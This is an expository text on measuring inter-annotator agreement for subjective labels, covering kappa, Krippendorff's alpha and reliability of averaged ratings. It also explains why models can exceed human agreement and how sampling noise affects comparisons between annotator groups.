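# Inter-annotator agreement on subjective labels and the transfer of models between annotator groups

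## Subjective labels, annotator groups and measures of agreement

Inter-annotator agreement is the extent to which annotators, the people who label data, give the same labels to the same material when they work separately. Much of machine learning depends on these labels. For example, a company that wants software to catch abusive comments first pays annotators to mark thousands of comments as toxic or fine, then trains a model to predict their labels.

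A label is subjective if careful, competent people can disagree about it without any of them being mistaken. For example, ten annotators might all understand the comment "Only an idiot would vote for this plan" but disagree about whether it is toxic. Six might mark it toxic because it insults everyone who favours the plan, while four mark it fine because it names nobody and political argument is often rude. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, contrasts judging whether a comment is toxic with judging whether an image contains a bird, where people mostly agree and a single true answer is a reasonable assumption.

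Projects usually combine the ten labels into one aggregated label, by taking a majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the average. Here the majority label is "toxic", and a model that learns only from aggregated labels gets no information about the four annotators who chose "fine". Projects can instead keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each label (here 60% toxic and 40% fine).

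Now suppose that five of the ten were students and five were workers from an online platform, and that four students but only two workers chose "toxic". A model that reproduced the students' majority label would be wrong according to the workers' majority. Yet the two groups may see rudeness the same way. Even if 60% of each group's full population would call the comment toxic, two random samples of five would differ by two votes or more about one time in three. One comment is not enough to separate a real difference of view from the effect of having few raters per item, and many datasets have only a handful of labels per item.

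### Who the annotators are

An annotator group is a set of people whom a project recruited or classified in the same way. The most detailed count of such groups comes from research on argument quality, meaning how sound, persuasive or constructive an argument is. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets, 85 of which were labelled at least partly by hand.

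In-house annotators are people whom a research team or company recruits directly. Some are experts who know the subject of the labelling task, often because they research it, and others are novices, usually students with no earlier experience of the task. Crowd workers come through an online platform that offers small paid jobs to anyone who meets the stated conditions. Of the 85 datasets, 39 used only in-house annotators, 27 used only crowd workers and five used both. The type of annotator was not reported for the other 14. Of the 39 in-house datasets, 13 used experts, 11 used novices and five used a mixture.

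Researchers often choose annotators for convenience. Romberg and colleagues found that 22 datasets were labelled by students or whoever was available. Other researchers chose people for their expertise (16 datasets), their command of the language (16) or because their labels matched those of experts (18). Only five datasets used a sample balanced on a characteristic such as gender or political leaning. On crowd platforms, researchers typically filter by language and past performance. For *Consistency is Key*, for instance, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) recruited through Prolific and admitted only people in the United States with English as their first language and a 100% approval rate on earlier jobs.

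These filters affect any later comparison. If a team keeps only the crowd workers who match the experts, those workers will agree with the experts, but we can infer little from this about crowd workers in general. Three of the datasets leave out annotators who were out of line with their fellow annotators, which by construction raises agreement within the group.

Annotator groups differ in background and working conditions as well as knowledge. In-house annotators had higher education in every case where Romberg and colleagues found the information, and many worked in language technology or a related field. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, James (2026) warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree closely because its members share biases. James also notes that flat payment per task rewards speed over care. A gap between experts and crowd workers can therefore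 reflect working conditions as well as opinions.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, Pₒ: the number of items on which two annotators chose the same label, divided by the number of items. Suppose annotators A and B each label 100 comments, with these results:

| | B: toxic | B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| A: fine | 10 | 70 | 80 |
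| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 10 + 70 = 80 of the 100 comments, so raw agreement is 0.80. But they would often agree even without reading the comments. Each labels 20% of comments "toxic". If each assigned labels at random at that rate, both would choose "toxic" on 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of comments and "fine" on 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is therefore 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.

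Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the annotators achieved:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In this example, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the two annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

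Kappa is sensitive to class balance, the relative frequency of the labels. If the 20 disagreements remain evenly split but the annotators now agree on 40 toxic comments and 40 fine ones, raw agreement is still 0.80. Chance agreement falls to 0.50, because each annotator now uses each label half the time, and kappa rises to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If one group labels a batch of mostly harmless comments and another labels an evenly mixed batch, their kappas can therefore differ widely even if members of both groups disagree equally often.

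Some researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient with a different chance term that stays higher when one label dominates. For the table above, it is about 0.71. But AC1 measures something different from kappa rather than correcting it. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that AC1 can be positive even when annotators label independently at the same lopsided rate. Two people who each labeled a random 20% of comments "toxic" would score about 0.53. Menzner and Leidner advise researchers to choose the main coefficient in advance and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label beside it. With those numbers, a reader can at least see why kappa is low.

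### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa needs the same two annotators on every item. Few crowdsourced datasets look like that: fifty workers may each label a different slice of the material. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, handles any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels and can take account of ordered scales. It works with disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

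Dₒ is the average disagreement between labels of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole pool regardless of item. For unordered categories (the "nominal" form), a pair counts 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ.

In the example, Dₒ is 20 / 100 = 0.20. The pool holds 200 labels, 40 "toxic" and 160 "fine". The chance that two labels drawn without replacement differ is 2 × 40 × 160 / (200 × 199), or about 0.3216. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20 / 0.3216, or about 0.378. This is slightly higher than kappa's 0.375 because the alpha formula, given, for instance, in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, has n − 1 (here 199) where a draw with replacement would have n. The difference shrinks as the dataset grows.

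James calls alpha and kappa mathematically equivalent for two annotators, unordered categories and no missing labels. This is only approximately right, partly because of sample size and partly because the two measures calculate chance agreement differently. If all 20 disagreements run the same way, so that A marks 30 comments toxic and B marks 10, alpha stays at 0.378 because the pool still holds 40 toxic labels. Kappa rises to about 0.41 because it calculates chance agreement from how often each annotator uses each label, and annotators with different rates would agree less often by chance. Kappa therefore goes up when one annotator is consistently stricter than the other, which is awkward for anyone comparing a strict group with a lenient one.

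Missing labels are little problem for alpha, because any item with at least two labels supplies pairs to compare. For ordered scales, a distance replaces the 0-or-1 rule. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the standard ordinal version, which counts all the ratings from one value to the other inclusive, subtracts half of the ratings at the two end values, and squares the result. Suppose a three-point scale has received 40 ratings of 1, 100 of 2 and 60 of 3. The distance between 1 and 2 is (140 − 70)² = 4,900, between 2 and 3 it is (160 − 80)² = 6,400, and between 1 and 3 it is (200 − 50)² = 22,500. A disagreement across the whole scale counts roughly four times as much as one between neighbouring values.

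James and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, both argue that the design of the labelling should decide the measure. Their advice comes down to this:

| Type of label | Who labels | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | The same two people label every item | Cohen's kappa |
| Ordered scale | The same two people label every item | Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, or ordinal alpha |
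| Categories | Three or more people per item, always the same number; the people may change | Fleiss' kappa, a relative of kappa that pools all annotators |
| Any type | Some labels are missing, or the number per item varies | Krippendorff's alpha, with a distance that fits the scale |
| Continuous scores | Two or more people | Intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items |

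Intraclass correlation has one version for a single rater's score and another for the mean of several raters' scores. The choice matters because a mean over many people can be quite reproducible even when any two of them agree poorly. Projects normally use kappa and alpha to measure agreement between individual labels. Neither separates pairs of annotators within a group from pairs across groups unless the researcher selects the pairs first, as in cross-kappa, a variant of kappa.

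Many papers do not follow this advice. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate common failings, so the share is not an estimate for the whole field.

### Cut-offs and confidence intervals

Many teams interpret kappa with the verbal scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values up to 0.20 are slight agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. A kappa of 0.375 is therefore fair, and the popular pass mark of 0.6 is at the lower edge of "substantial". Users of alpha more often follow Krippendorff's convention, under which values above 0.667 support tentative conclusions and those above 0.80 firm ones.

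Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their boundaries, and the example above shows how little their categories can mean. The annotators had the same number of disagreements on both batches, but their agreement was "fair" on the lopsided batch and at the top of "moderate" on the balanced one. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and found no accepted threshold for good agreement. Most of the researchers who had managed such projects still calculated agreement and tried to raise it, and felt that outsiders would not trust their labels otherwise.

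Caban proposes thresholds that rise with the stakes, from 0.67 for exploratory work to 0.70 for scoring safety or bias and 0.80 where a score decides whether a system goes into use. This is more sensible than a single threshold, but the tiers are still fixed numbers and still have the class-balance problem. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), on labelling in education research, ties the required level to the use of the data. For example, labels with a low kappa may still be good enough to pick out illustrative cases for teacher training. This seems the better approach for subjective labels, because requiring 0.667 on the toxicity of political insults in effect requires people to share one view of those insults.

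A score also needs a confidence interval, a range showing how much it might change with a different sample. James treats this as essential. For the 100 comments above, the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.60. That interval runs from "slight" to the top of "moderate" on the Landis-Koch scale. Two groups with kappas of 0.30 and 0.45 on batches of this size could easily have the same underlying level of agreement.

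Researchers often obtain intervals by bootstrapping. They draw items at random from the dataset, with replacement, until they have a new dataset of the original size, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), a study of people who labelled techniques of social influence in texts, used 10,000 repetitions. Because this method resamples the items but keeps the same annotators, the interval reflects only the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. When a group consists of three experts, the choice of experts may well be a larger source of uncertainty.

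James also recommends reporting how many people labelled each item, what data is missing, how the labels were distributed, and who the annotators were and how they trained. Even with these details, agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right, because annotators can all misunderstand the concept in the same way, as Harvey and colleagues observe. James cautions against treating agreement as a hard ceiling on model performance.

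### Why annotators disagree

An agreement coefficient does not show why annotators disagree, and different causes call for different responses. Harvey and colleagues list five causes, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes an earlier list by Sandri and colleagues with four: sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. These four are enough for comparing groups.

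**Slips** happen when an annotator is tired, clicks the wrong button or skims for keywords. The label then does not reflect what the annotator would say after a careful reading. Feedback, retraining and removing careless annotators all help.

Vague instructions cause disagreement when they leave a choice open and annotators make it differently. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example "Berlin decided ...", where "Berlin" could be labelled as a place or as an organisation (a government). Once the guidelines specify which label to use, most of the disagreement should disappear.

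**Ambiguous items** lack the information needed to apply the instructions, even though the instructions are clear. Better instructions cannot supply that information. The same paper's example is a slur that members of the targeted group have reclaimed. Whether a post containing it is hateful depends on who wrote the post, which the text alone may not reveal.

**Differing views.** Two people can understand the item and the instructions in the same way and still judge the item differently, because they hold different values or have had different experiences.

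Instructions can greatly affect how much annotators agree. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa was 0.20 in the group asked whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, 0.78 in the group told to apply detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in the group given only a short definition of hate speech.

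Random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to the annotators themselves. Those with detailed guidelines had presumably not changed their minds about hate speech; they were applying someone else's rule. Their labels suit a platform that needs its own policy enforced, but not a researcher who wants to know what people find hateful. The result for the short definition shows that a definition that looks adequate may leave annotators almost as free as no definition. If experts and crowd workers then interpret it differently, the data will show a difference between groups that a page of extra guidance might have removed.

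Project managers often blame annotators for low agreement. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated all labels with low agreement as errors and refused to pay large numbers of annotators for them. Disagreement on that scale more probably came from unclear instructions or unanswerable items.

### Labelling the same item twice

Researchers can check for slips by measuring intra-annotator agreement, which compares the labels that one person gives the same item before and after a delay. If someone marks a comment toxic in March and fine in April, differences in values between annotators can't explain the change. The check is inexpensive, but Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported it among more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

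They then had sixteen crowd workers label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later. The tasks were detecting offensive language, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and deciding whether a word refers back to something. On average, a worker gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, while two different workers agreed in 66.7%.

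Those two figures are closer than one might expect. If everyone had the same leanings on every item and only wavered from one occasion to the next, two people would agree about as often as one person agrees with their own earlier labels, around 74% of the time. On that reasoning, lasting differences between people account for only 7.5 of the 33.3 percentage points of disagreement, and wavering accounts for the rest. However, the sample was small, and Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so people would probably label ordinary material more consistently.

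The team also tried, without success, to sort items using the two kinds of agreement. They expected an item to be subjective if people disagreed with each other but repeated their own labels, and ambiguous or difficult if people also contradicted themselves. Two postdoctoral researchers classified the items by hand as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their categories had no significant relation to the measured agreement. The two researchers' agreement with each other was also low, with kappa ranging from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks. The hand-made categories may be at fault as much as the method, but for now a repeat test cannot reliably distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones.

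Having annotators rate the same items twice can show that carelessness is an unlikely explanation for low agreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI-written responses on a five-point scale. Ordinal alpha between annotators was only 0.329 for similarity of meaning and 0.606 for similarity of form. When annotators saw a pair again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. One point is a fair distance on a five-point scale, so the ratings were not perfectly stable, but gross slips do not explain an alpha of 0.329.

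Annotators may also change a label the second time because they have learned from the task. In the *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated at 0.678 with each other, but at 0.579 and 0.419 with their own earlier scores. Random carelessness would not bring two people closer together, so more plausibly both had come to understand the scale in a similar way. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* compares labels from before and after a project to look for this kind of learning. A group's agreement can therefore depend on when in a project the team measures it, and differences between practised experts and newly hired crowd workers may partly reflect how much practice each group has had.

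## What agreement implies for the lowest error a model can reach

Researchers often claim that a model cannot agree with people more than people agree with each other. On this view, if two annotators give the same label to 68% of comments, no model can match an annotator on more than 68%, and a model that reaches 68% cannot improve further. Low agreement on a subjective label would then limit every model trained on it, even with only one annotator group.

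Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, tried to trace the claim to its source. They found six papers that stated it outright, some by leading researchers in computational linguistics, but none cited evidence. A professional literature search service found no source either.

The claim is still popular. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) uses a language model to grade meeting summaries and treats agreement between two human annotators as "the ceiling" for this judge. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) calls human annotations "a clear upper bound" on performance. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.17 between human annotators and concludes that this "caps everything", although every model in the study agreed with the expert annotator more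 closely than that.

### Why a model can beat annotator agreement

Suppose 80% of a group would call a comment toxic and 20% would call it fine. Two members drawn at random both choose "toxic" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose "fine" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. A model that always answers "toxic" for this comment matches a random member 80% of the time. In general, if a share p of the group picks the majority label, two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while the best prediction matches a random annotator with probability p.

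The model has the lower error because it always predicts the majority label. Two annotators can disagree because either one may be the one in five who departs from the majority, whereas the model and an annotator disagree only when the annotator does. Inoshita (2026) states in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* that, for any number of labels, the lowest possible error against a random annotator is 1 minus the share of the most popular label, which is 0.20 here.

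That minimum applies to a model that isn't told whose label it is predicting. If the same people are always in the minority, a model given the annotator's identity can reach a lower error. Having people label the same items twice can reveal such lasting differences between annotators. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that, for yes/no labels, these differences exist only if two people disagree more often than one person contradicts their own earlier label. If the two rates are equal, the annotator's identity doesn't help the model.

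### The range for a whole dataset

Real datasets mix easy items with divisive ones. Suppose each label comes from a random member of the annotator group, and let A be the average agreement between two members across all items. How accurate could a model be if it knew the majority label of every item?

For one yes/no item, let d be the majority's lead, p − (1 − p), which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous item. Agreement on the item is (1 + d²)/2, and the best accuracy is (1 + d)/2. If average agreement across the dataset is A, the average of d² is 2A − 1. The best accuracy across the dataset depends on the average of d, so we need to know how large or small that average can be for a given A.

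Since d lies between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d. The average of d is therefore at least 2A − 1, which makes the best accuracy at least A. In the other direction, the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √(2A − 1). Together these give:

A ≤ best accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A = 0.68, the best accuracy lies between 0.68 and 0.80. Both ends are possible:

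| Dataset | Agreement between two annotators | Best accuracy against one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Every item splits the group 80/20 | 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 36% of items are unanimous, 64% split the group 50/50 | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 | 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68 |

In the second dataset the common claim is true, because half the group will reject any answer to a divisive item. In the first, the model can beat annotator agreement by 12 percentage points. Agreement is thus a lower limit on the best achievable accuracy, although an actual model may fall well short of both agreement and that best accuracy. We need the label distribution of each item, not just the agreement figure, to determine which kind of dataset we have.

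This range is equivalent to a classic result about the nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by copying the label of the most similar item in its training data. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart derived an inequality relating this classifier's error to the lowest possible error. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), a study of attacks that identify websites from encrypted traffic, sets out the inequality. With unlimited data, the most similar item is nearly identical to the new one, so copying its label is like asking a second annotator. *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML* (2020) uses an equivalent formula to judge whether noisy labels can support a target accuracy. The inequality also covers more than two labels. With five labels and an agreement of 0.68, the best possible accuracy is at most about 0.82.

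We can restate the range in terms of kappa if annotators use "toxic" and "fine" equally often. Chance agreement is then 0.5, and an agreement of 0.68 is a kappa of 0.36. The best model's kappa against one annotator lies between 0.36 and its square root, 0.60.

### Systems that exceeded annotator agreement

Boguslav and Cohen also had the literature search service look for counterexamples. Six of about 100 candidate papers qualified, and they reported 20 systems that scored above annotator agreement. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes and spotting heart attacks in health records. Across the 20 systems, median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

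The service was looking for exceptions, so we can't infer how common they are. Some of the comparisons also mix measures. Most of the papers scored their systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's flags that are correct with the share of relevant items that it flags. F1 and kappa are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. One of the six papers was about detecting lies in trial recordings, and its human agreement was barely above chance, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.20. Whether a witness lied is a matter of fact, so we can learn little about subjective labels from this case.

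For factual tasks of that sort, low agreement limits the annotators' accuracy rather than the model's. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if annotators tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy cannot exceed the square root of their mean pairwise agreement, where the mean includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. A large panel with an agreement of 0.68 can therefore be at most about 82% accurate on average, and a model could be more accurate.

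Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations, so they knew exactly how the labels arose. Each item was a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and each of two simulated annotators labelled it 1 with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An item at 0 was therefore equally likely to get either label, and an item at 2 was labelled 1 about 88% of the time. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model with the same mathematical form as the annotators' labelling rule.

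Over 100 runs, the two annotators had an average kappa of 0.16 with each other, while the model had about 0.35 with each of them. The two labels were equally common, so the range above puts the best possible kappa between 0.16 and 0.40, and the model was close to the upper end.

A model of exactly the right form has an unfair advantage, so Richie and colleagues ran a second experiment under less favorable conditions. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made them more consistent, and let them use a second variable that the model did not have. In half of the settings, they also made the model's predictions partly random. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times, and the model beat annotator agreement in 46 of them.

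All eight failures involved the hidden variable, and seven of them also had random predictions. In the eighth, the annotators were highly consistent, shared one threshold and relied heavily on the variable that the model lacked. In this situation, people do set a standard that a model cannot meet, because they agree by using information that the model doesn't have. For example, readers who follow a country's politics may all recognise a coded insult that looks harmless in the text alone.

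The differences between the annotators helped the model. One was strict and the other lenient, and the model learned a threshold roughly halfway between them, so it was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. Similarly, a model trained on labels from both strict experts and lenient crowd workers might agree with each group better than the groups agree with each other, without reproducing either group's standard.

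Automatic judges now provide many real examples. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) had four people rate how well each of 168 AI-generated images matched a description, on a scale from 0 to 2. The average weighted kappa between pairs of people was 0.531 (appendix, "A human ceiling"). The judge, a vision-language model, had a kappa of 0.729 with the majority rating of the four, higher than any pair of people had with each other.

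Most of that jump comes from the change of target, since the majority vote of four annotators is much steadier than any one annotator's label. Against single annotators, the judge's kappa was between 0.532 and 0.581, only slightly above the human average. A fairer comparison also measures people against an average. Each annotator's ratings correlated at 0.587 to 0.657 with the average of the other three, and the judge's correlated at 0.698 with the average of all four. The judge did exceed the supposed ceiling, but by much less than the difference between 0.729 and 0.531.

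Comparisons against individual annotators avoid this problem. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts agreed with each other on 92.6% of annotations and with a language-model pipeline on 95.7%. For a yes/no label, the formula above allows up to about 96%. In *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI systems rebuild scientific figures, an automatic judge matched a person's choice between two figures 72.4% of the time, while two people matched each other 59.1% of the time. The formula would allow the judge only about 71%. Sampling error could explain the excess, since only 154 pairs of figures had more than one annotator and the human percentage could easily be several points too low.

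Low agreement is still a warning sign that a model may perform poorly. In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, annotator agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 across runs, and Boguslav and Cohen found a rank correlation of 0.51 across the published systems they collected. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had language models and people label texts from 14 earlier studies. Excluding the oldest model, the average alpha between people and models was 0.47 to 0.64 in the seven studies with higher agreement, compared with 0.61 between people. In the other seven, it was 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models and 0.28 between people. These models agreed with people less in the low-agreement studies, but still more than people agreed with each other.

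Foley (2018) argues in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels* that we should distrust scores above human level on a dataset. Foley took 343 web pages that several people had rated for how controversial they were. To simulate a person, Foley drew one of each page's labels at random and scored it against another random draw, repeating this 10,000 times. The median AUC, which measures how well a system ranks controversial pages above the rest, was 0.852. The best published model had already reached 0.856, so Foley concluded that nobody should believe a higher score without more labels.

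The test simulates a person as one noisy rater, so 0.852 is the level of a typical person, not the limit for a model. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates the two levels separately. Foley's practical warning is still sound. The middle 90% of simulated scores ran from 0.818 to 0.884, so with so few pages, a model at 0.87 is hard to distinguish from one at 0.85. Researchers who keep tuning models on the same small dataset may also fit the quirks of its labels.

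### Estimating the lowest error from a few labels

In principle, a team can estimate the lowest error directly, without a trained model, by averaging the minority share over all items. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) develops this approach for yes/no labels. But with few raters per item, the observed shares can be far from the true shares.

If an item splits the group 60/40, the lowest error a model can reach on it is 0.40. Three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), and the lowest error will then appear to be 0. Otherwise, one of the three will disagree, and it will appear to be 1/3. The apparent lowest error therefore averages 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24, compared with the true 0.40.

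Inoshita shows how much the estimate depends on the method for GoEmotions, a dataset of comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.41 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven categories, the estimated lowest error is 0.258 from the raw shares and 0.391 from a method that corrects for the small number of raters. A standard classifier had an error of 0.388, which leaves plenty of room to improve under the first estimate but none under the second.

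Some of the disagreement also comes from slips, which a better-run project could remove. After allowing for both problems, Inoshita claims only that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is unavoidable. That figure holds only for one pool of annotators, one set of instructions and one list of emotions. Another group would have its own label distributions and lowest error.

Estimates of the lowest possible error can also be too high. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes a case where the estimated minimum was larger than the error an image model had already achieved. This can happen when the labels overstate how uncertain people are.

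### The reliability of an average rating

When a project trains and tests on average ratings, the relevant measure of agreement is the reliability of the mean, which is how well another set of raters from the same group would reproduce those averages. It rises with the number of raters because their individual differences partly cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, predicts the gain. If r is the reliability of a single rating, the reliability of the mean of k ratings is:

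k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested this on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that people had rated for similarity from 1 to 10. They collected 13 new ratings of every pair on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, then repeated the process. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two rounds and 0.940 between the averages of 13 ratings. The formula predicts 13 × 0.574 / (1 + 12 × 0.574), or about 0.946, for the averages.

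Researchers who use WordSim-353 use only the average ratings. The reliability of individual ratings is too low for even a tentative conclusion under Krippendorff's convention, but it doesn't measure the reliability of those averages. Wong and Paritosh sensibly recommend reporting both figures, since the first describes the labelling process and the second describes the data that a model learns from. They know of no formula for calculating the second figure for majority votes on yes/no labels, so a team has to repeat the labelling or simulate a repeat by resampling.

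Reliability also sets an upper limit on correlation. A model that exactly predicted the average rating each item would get from the whole group would correlate with the observed averages at the square root of their reliability, as *SCRIBE* (2026) explains. For WordSim-353, that is √0.940, or 0.97, for the mean of 13 ratings and √0.574, or 0.76, for a single rating. The second figure is well above the 0.574 correlation between two raters, again because comparing this model with a rater involves one noisy score instead of two.

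When individual ratings are less reliable, the ceiling can be low even for their averages. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) collected ratings of how safe street images look. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, and with an average of 7.4 ratings per image, the highest correlation a model could reach was 0.737. The model's correlation of 0.262 was poor even against that ceiling, though less poor than against a ceiling of 1.

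The standard formulas assume that every item has the same number of ratings and a similar level of disagreement. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) drops both assumptions by estimating the noise item by item. To check the method, Cumlin split the raters of four datasets in half and used one half to predict how well the two halves' averages would correlate. For film ratings, the predicted correlation was 0.734 and the actual correlation was 0.728. The prediction was less accurate for one set of speech recordings, where the predicted correlation was 0.258 and the actual correlation was 0.297.

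A ceiling of this kind helps locate a model's weaknesses. Cumlin examined a model that predicts speech quality and found a correlation of 0.392 for recordings with bursts of distortion. The ceiling was 0.701 for those recordings and 0.954 for the full dataset. So noisy ratings explain part of the poor result, but the model also scored well below the ceiling for those recordings.

### Separating true differences from sampling noise

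All of this assumes that training and test labels come from the same group. Suppose that 80% of students but only 40% of crowd workers would call a comment toxic. A model that has learned the students' majority label predicts "toxic" and matches 40% of the workers. A random student would match a random worker 44% of the time (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), so even a perfect model of the students' majority label can agree with the workers less often than the students do. This can't happen within a single group, where the best model always matches the annotators at least as often as they match each other.

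For average ratings, we can write down what a measured gap between groups contains. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two groups' underlying averages for an item. Each observed average M differs from its μ because only a few people rated the item. If they rated independently, the variance of that error is the group's rating variance σ² divided by its number of raters n. The errors of the two groups are unrelated, so their variances add:

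expected (M₁ − M₂)² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + σ₁²/n₁ + σ₂²/n₂

The first term is the true squared difference between the groups, and the other two are sampling noise. Suppose three people from one group and ten from the other rate an item, and ratings have a variance of 0.5 in both groups. The noise then has a variance of 0.5/3 + 0.5/10, or about 0.217, and a standard deviation of 0.465. Under a normal approximation, two groups with identical views would still appear to differ on an item by an average of about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.37 rating points.

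This is the noise floor, the gap that small numbers of raters produce on their own. With the same variance of 0.5, it depends on the number of raters as follows:

| Raters per item in each group | Average gap between identical groups |
|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.46 |
| 3 and 10 | 0.37 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.25 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.11 |

When one group has three raters and the other has ten, the group of three contributes more than three quarters of the noise variance, so adding raters to the larger group reduces the noise only slightly. Noise can also obscure a real difference. If the groups truly differed by 0.3 points on every item, the average gap with these group sizes would rise only from 0.37 to about 0.45. Distances between whole label distributions also have a noise floor, but it must be calculated differently.

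Squared gaps are easier to interpret than absolute ones because the noise simply adds to them. If the mean squared gap across many items is 0.30 and the noise accounts for 0.217, the remaining 0.083 corresponds to a typical true difference of about 0.29 points. The calculation needs at least two individual ratings per item from each group, since the variance can't be estimated from one. A dataset that contains only aggregated labels is therefore not enough.

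Adding items makes this estimate more precise if different people rate different items, but it helps less if the same three experts rate everything. If one of them is unusually harsh, the expert average will be too low on every item, however many there are. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the four annotators rated the same images on a scale from 0 to 2, and their average ratings ranged from 0.82 to 1.26. With a panel that small, a researcher could easily mistake one person's strictness for a trait of the whole profession.

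### Why a model can transfer better than the labels it learned from

In group transfer, a model trained on one group's labels predicts the labels of another. A model that reproduced the three-rater averages of its training group would have a mean absolute error of 0.37, the full noise floor, when tested against the ten-rater averages of a second group with identical views.

A model that has instead learned the training group's underlying average avoids the noise in its training labels, so only the noise of the ten test raters remains and the error falls to about 0.18. Training can bring a model close to this average because the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the expected rating, a standard result that Cumlin also relies on. The training data contains thousands of items, each rated by a few people. One comment may happen to get three lenient raters and a similar comment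 three harsh ones, but a model averages out these differences if it fits the overall pattern rather than memorising individual labels.

The lowest possible error also depends on the direction of transfer. If the model learns from the ten-rater group and we test it against the three-rater group, even perfect knowledge of the underlying averages leaves an error of about 0.33, compared with 0.18 in the other direction. The groups in this example have the same views and differ only in the number of raters, but a reader who saw the two errors might conclude that the three-rater group was harder to predict or held more unusual opinions. Comparisons between experts, students and crowd workers, such as those in argument-quality research, can easily have this problem.

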